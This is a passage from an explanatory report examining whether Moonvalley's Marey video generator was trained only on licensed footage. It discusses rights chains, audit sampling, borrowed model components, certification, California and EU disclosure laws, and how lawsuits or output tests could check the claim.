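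Suppose a film student sells Moonvalley a 20-second shot of a dancer in a street market, with a song playing at one of the stalls and a mural on the wall behind. The student probably owns the copyright in the footage, but some film schools claim the copyright in anything students shoot with school equipment. The song has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and the student almost certainly owns neither. The dancer may have signed a release that was written for a student documentary and does not mention AI, and the muralist may not know the shot exists.

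Moonvalley could have dealt with the song by deleting the soundtrack, but the mural is harder because it is part of the picture. An exception such as fair use may have let the student film the mural in passing, but it would not necessarily let a company copy it to train a commercial model. Talukdar said that every pixel had a sign-off from its owner, which, taken literally, would have to include the muralist.

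If a partner packaged the footage, as TechCrunch reported, that partner has to obtain valid rights from the student before it can pass them on to Moonvalley. Moonvalley then relies on paperwork the partner collected.

Marey's training set is too large for anyone to check clip by clip, so an auditor would take a random sample. If the set held 200,000 hours, that would be 36 million clips of 20 seconds. If all 3,000 clips in a sample had good paperwork, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about one clip in 1,000 lacked it (the rule of thumb is three divided by the sample size). That rate would still allow up to about 36,000 clips without good paperwork in the full set.

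Even a complete chain of title may rest on old contracts. PetaPixel's *Moonvalley Releases Marey, an 'Ethical' AI Video Tool Built for Pro Filmmakers* objected in July 2025 that creators may have agreed to licensing terms long before the technology existed. The permission may be legally sound even though someone who uploaded a clip in 2015 is unlikely to have been thinking of video generators. Adobe had this problem with Firefly. It says it trained Firefly on its stock library in accordance with contributors' licence agreements, but VentureBeat noted that some contributors were unhappy about it.

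Moonvalley does not seem to have answered this objection directly. The closest thing to a reply came that month, when Talukdar told Tech Brew that the licences grant a permanent right to generate video, a term nobody would have written into a contract before generative AI. The objection is therefore weak for footage that Moonvalley licensed directly from filmmakers. It is stronger for footage from agencies, since an agency could sign a new contract with Moonvalley while relying on old ones with its own contributors. Talukdar did not say how much of the footage came from agencies.

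### Could unlicensed footage have got in anyway?

To confirm that Marey was trained only on licensed footage, an auditor would need a complete inventory of the training data and records linking that inventory to the training runs. Without those records, a company could leave scraped footage out of the inventory.

Mooser told Barmack in October 2025 that every frame and every dataset was documented and defensible. If so, Moonvalley could have shown the records to an auditor without publishing its suppliers' names, but there is no public sign that it did.

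A company can describe its licences truthfully and still leave out something important, as Adobe's experience with Firefly shows. Adobe's *Commitments to creators* says the company trains Firefly only on licensed content, such as Adobe Stock, and public-domain works. But Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe Stock. Adobe had a licence from each contributor, but that did not give it permission from the artists whose work Midjourney had used.

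The same thing could have happened to Marey if suppliers sold AI-generated clips. It probably did not happen on a large scale, because buyers paid too little for footage. At fal.ai's rate of $1.50 for five seconds, a minute of Marey's own output costs $18, while the buyers in Bloomberg's January 2025 story paid at most $4 a minute. Cheaper generators existed, but a filmmaker with hours of leftover B-roll had little reason to use them. Generated clips are more likely to have entered through a stock library, where contributors can upload a clip once and sell it many times.

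### The other models inside a video generator

A video generator usually combines several neural networks, and a developer may train them on different data. In a typical system, an autoencoder compresses each training clip into a much smaller array of numbers and can turn such arrays back into video. A captioning model writes a description of the clip, because leftover B-roll rarely comes with one. A text encoder then converts the description into numbers.

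The diffusion transformer then learns how the descriptions relate to the clips. In one common version of the method, the software mixes z with random noise, ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

The transformer receives z_t, t and c, and predicts ε − z, the direction from the clip towards the noise. The software corrects the transformer's errors over a huge number of examples. To make a new video, the software starts with pure noise and the numbers for a customer's prompt, and uses the transformer's predictions to move step by step away from the noise. The autoencoder turns the result into a video.

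Developers often borrow some of these parts. *Motif-Video 2B*, another company's generator, has a text encoder adapted from Google's Gemma 3 language model. Early in training, its developers also trained it partly to match the internal numbers of V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. The small research models in *Dancing Stick Figures* (2026) use a frozen text encoder, which doesn't change during training, and some of them start with values from an image model instead of random ones. Any borrowed part may have learned from scraped material, even if the developer licensed every clip it used itself.

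Moonvalley disclosed very little about Marey's parts. Talukdar told VentureBeat that it was a diffusion-transformer model, but did not identify the text encoder, autoencoder or captioning model. Moonvalley may have built its own. *STIV* (2025), for example, used an in-house text encoder for its video model. It is therefore unknown whether scraped data reached Marey through these parts. Talukdar called the strictest standard a "rabbit hole" and "an absolute extreme", which suggests that Moonvalley did not apply it to every part.

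Moonvalley also did not say whether Marey started from the weights of an earlier model, such as the company's own 2023 generators, whose training data is unknown. Bińkowski said in the roundtable that training a big model was "a one-time thing". This is consistent with training Marey from scratch, but he was explaining why the company could not train a second model for comparison.

These gaps matter less to a studio than to an artist who objects to scraping in principle. A text encoder that has processed only text cannot reproduce somebody's shot. An autoencoder produces the final pixels, but it mostly learns general features such as edges and textures. Starting Marey's training from the weights of a video model trained on scraped clips would be much more worrying, because Marey could retain what that model had learned from particular films.

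### Fairly Trained's certification

Ed Newton-Rex, who quit the AI company Stability AI over its use of unlicensed work, founded the nonprofit Fairly Trained, which offers its Licensed Model certification to generative models that use no copyrighted work without a licence. Models that rely on fair use do not qualify.

An applicant for certification answers written questions about its training data and about how it stops employees from using anything else. In Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, Newton-Rex called the process largely "trust-based" and said, "We don't come in and dive into your systems." A certificate for Marey would have shown that Moonvalley had given an independent organisation detailed answers, but not that anybody had looked at the footage.

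Fairly Trained also certifies individual parts of a system. Since 2024, companies that choose this option have had to tell users which parts are certified and which are not, according to its *Updating our individual model certification*. This would have suited Marey, because Moonvalley could have sought certification for the diffusion transformer alone and told users that the rest was not certified.

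Moonvalley was not on Fairly Trained's online list of certified companies on 13 December 2025. This is only weak evidence that it had no certificate, because the list also omitted Jen and Kits AI, two audio companies with individually certified models. The image company Bria, one of the first nine companies to qualify, was missing too, perhaps because certification is annual.

A web search turned up no certification of Marey. Moonvalley would have had an obvious reason to advertise one, but its product page, *Built to Match Your Ambition*, which promises "No scraped content", does not mention any. Moonvalley probably never got certified, though it may never have applied.

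### Did the law require Moonvalley to publish anything?

California law almost certainly required Moonvalley to publish information about Marey's training data. *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (California Legislature, 2024) required developers to post this information by 1 January 2026 if they offered a generative AI system to the state's public and had released it since 2022. According to *Natasha Lyonne says AI has an ethics problem* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Marey was still on public sale less than two weeks before the deadline. Moonvalley did not end subscription renewals until March. The law's exemptions cover security, aircraft and defence systems, and none fits a video generator for filmmakers.

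The law requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, the rough number of data points, and whether they bought or licensed the data. It also requires disclosures about copyrighted material and synthetic data. Moonvalley's disclosures would have given outsiders some idea of the size of Marey's training set, and might have revealed whether it included clips from the company's simulation environment.

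Web searches turned up no such document from Moonvalley, or from Reka after the merger. Moonvalley may have posted one and later removed it, or may never have posted one because it was about to withdraw the product from public sale. Ignoring the deadline carried little risk. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law has no compliance mechanism and does not define the "high-level" summary it requires.

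Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law, but the challenge did not suspend Moonvalley's duty to comply. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

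Even a full disclosure would have left much of the claim unchecked. As Popular AI notes, the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. The law covers data "used by the developer", which probably excludes data another company used to train a borrowed text encoder.

The EU's rules are harder to apply to Marey. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content using an official template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duty began in August 2025. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025) described the result in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail".

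The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and Marey may well have counted as one. The Commission's guidelines generally include text-to-video models that took more than 10²³ calculations to train. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second each, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would pass that threshold in about three days, and a company with $70 million could afford far more. No summary for Marey has turned up, but it may not be due yet, because the Act gives models already on the European market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Marey went on general sale in July 2025, so it has until 2027 if Moonvalley sold it in the EU at that point and version 1.5, released on 14 August, did not count as a new model.

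### What could a lawsuit or a test reveal?

A lawsuit could reveal far more than either disclosure law. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that a US magistrate judge approved a protocol for the studios' case against Midjourney in September 2026. The protocol requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. A similar order against Moonvalley could largely settle whether Marey was trained only on licensed footage, though the public might see only what came up in court.

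A web search turned up no copyright suit against Moonvalley. This is only weak evidence for the claim, because the owner of an obscure clip would have no way of knowing if Moonvalley had used it, and copyright owners have less incentive to sue a small startup than Midjourney.

Anyone with access to Marey could also prompt it for particular films or characters and compare the results with the originals. A near-exact copy of a shot its owner never licensed would be strong evidence against Moonvalley's claim. A recognisable Shrek would be weaker evidence, because Marey could have learned the character from a film poster in a licensed street scene.

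Tests that found no copies would prove little, because models closely reproduce only a small part of their training data and a developer can filter out suspicious prompts. Testers can recognise a copy only if they have seen the original or can search a collection that contains it, so they would struggle to spot copies of the obscure old footage that worried Talukdar. No published test of this kind on Marey has turned up, and outsiders would find it hard to run one now that Moonvalley has ended public subscriptions.
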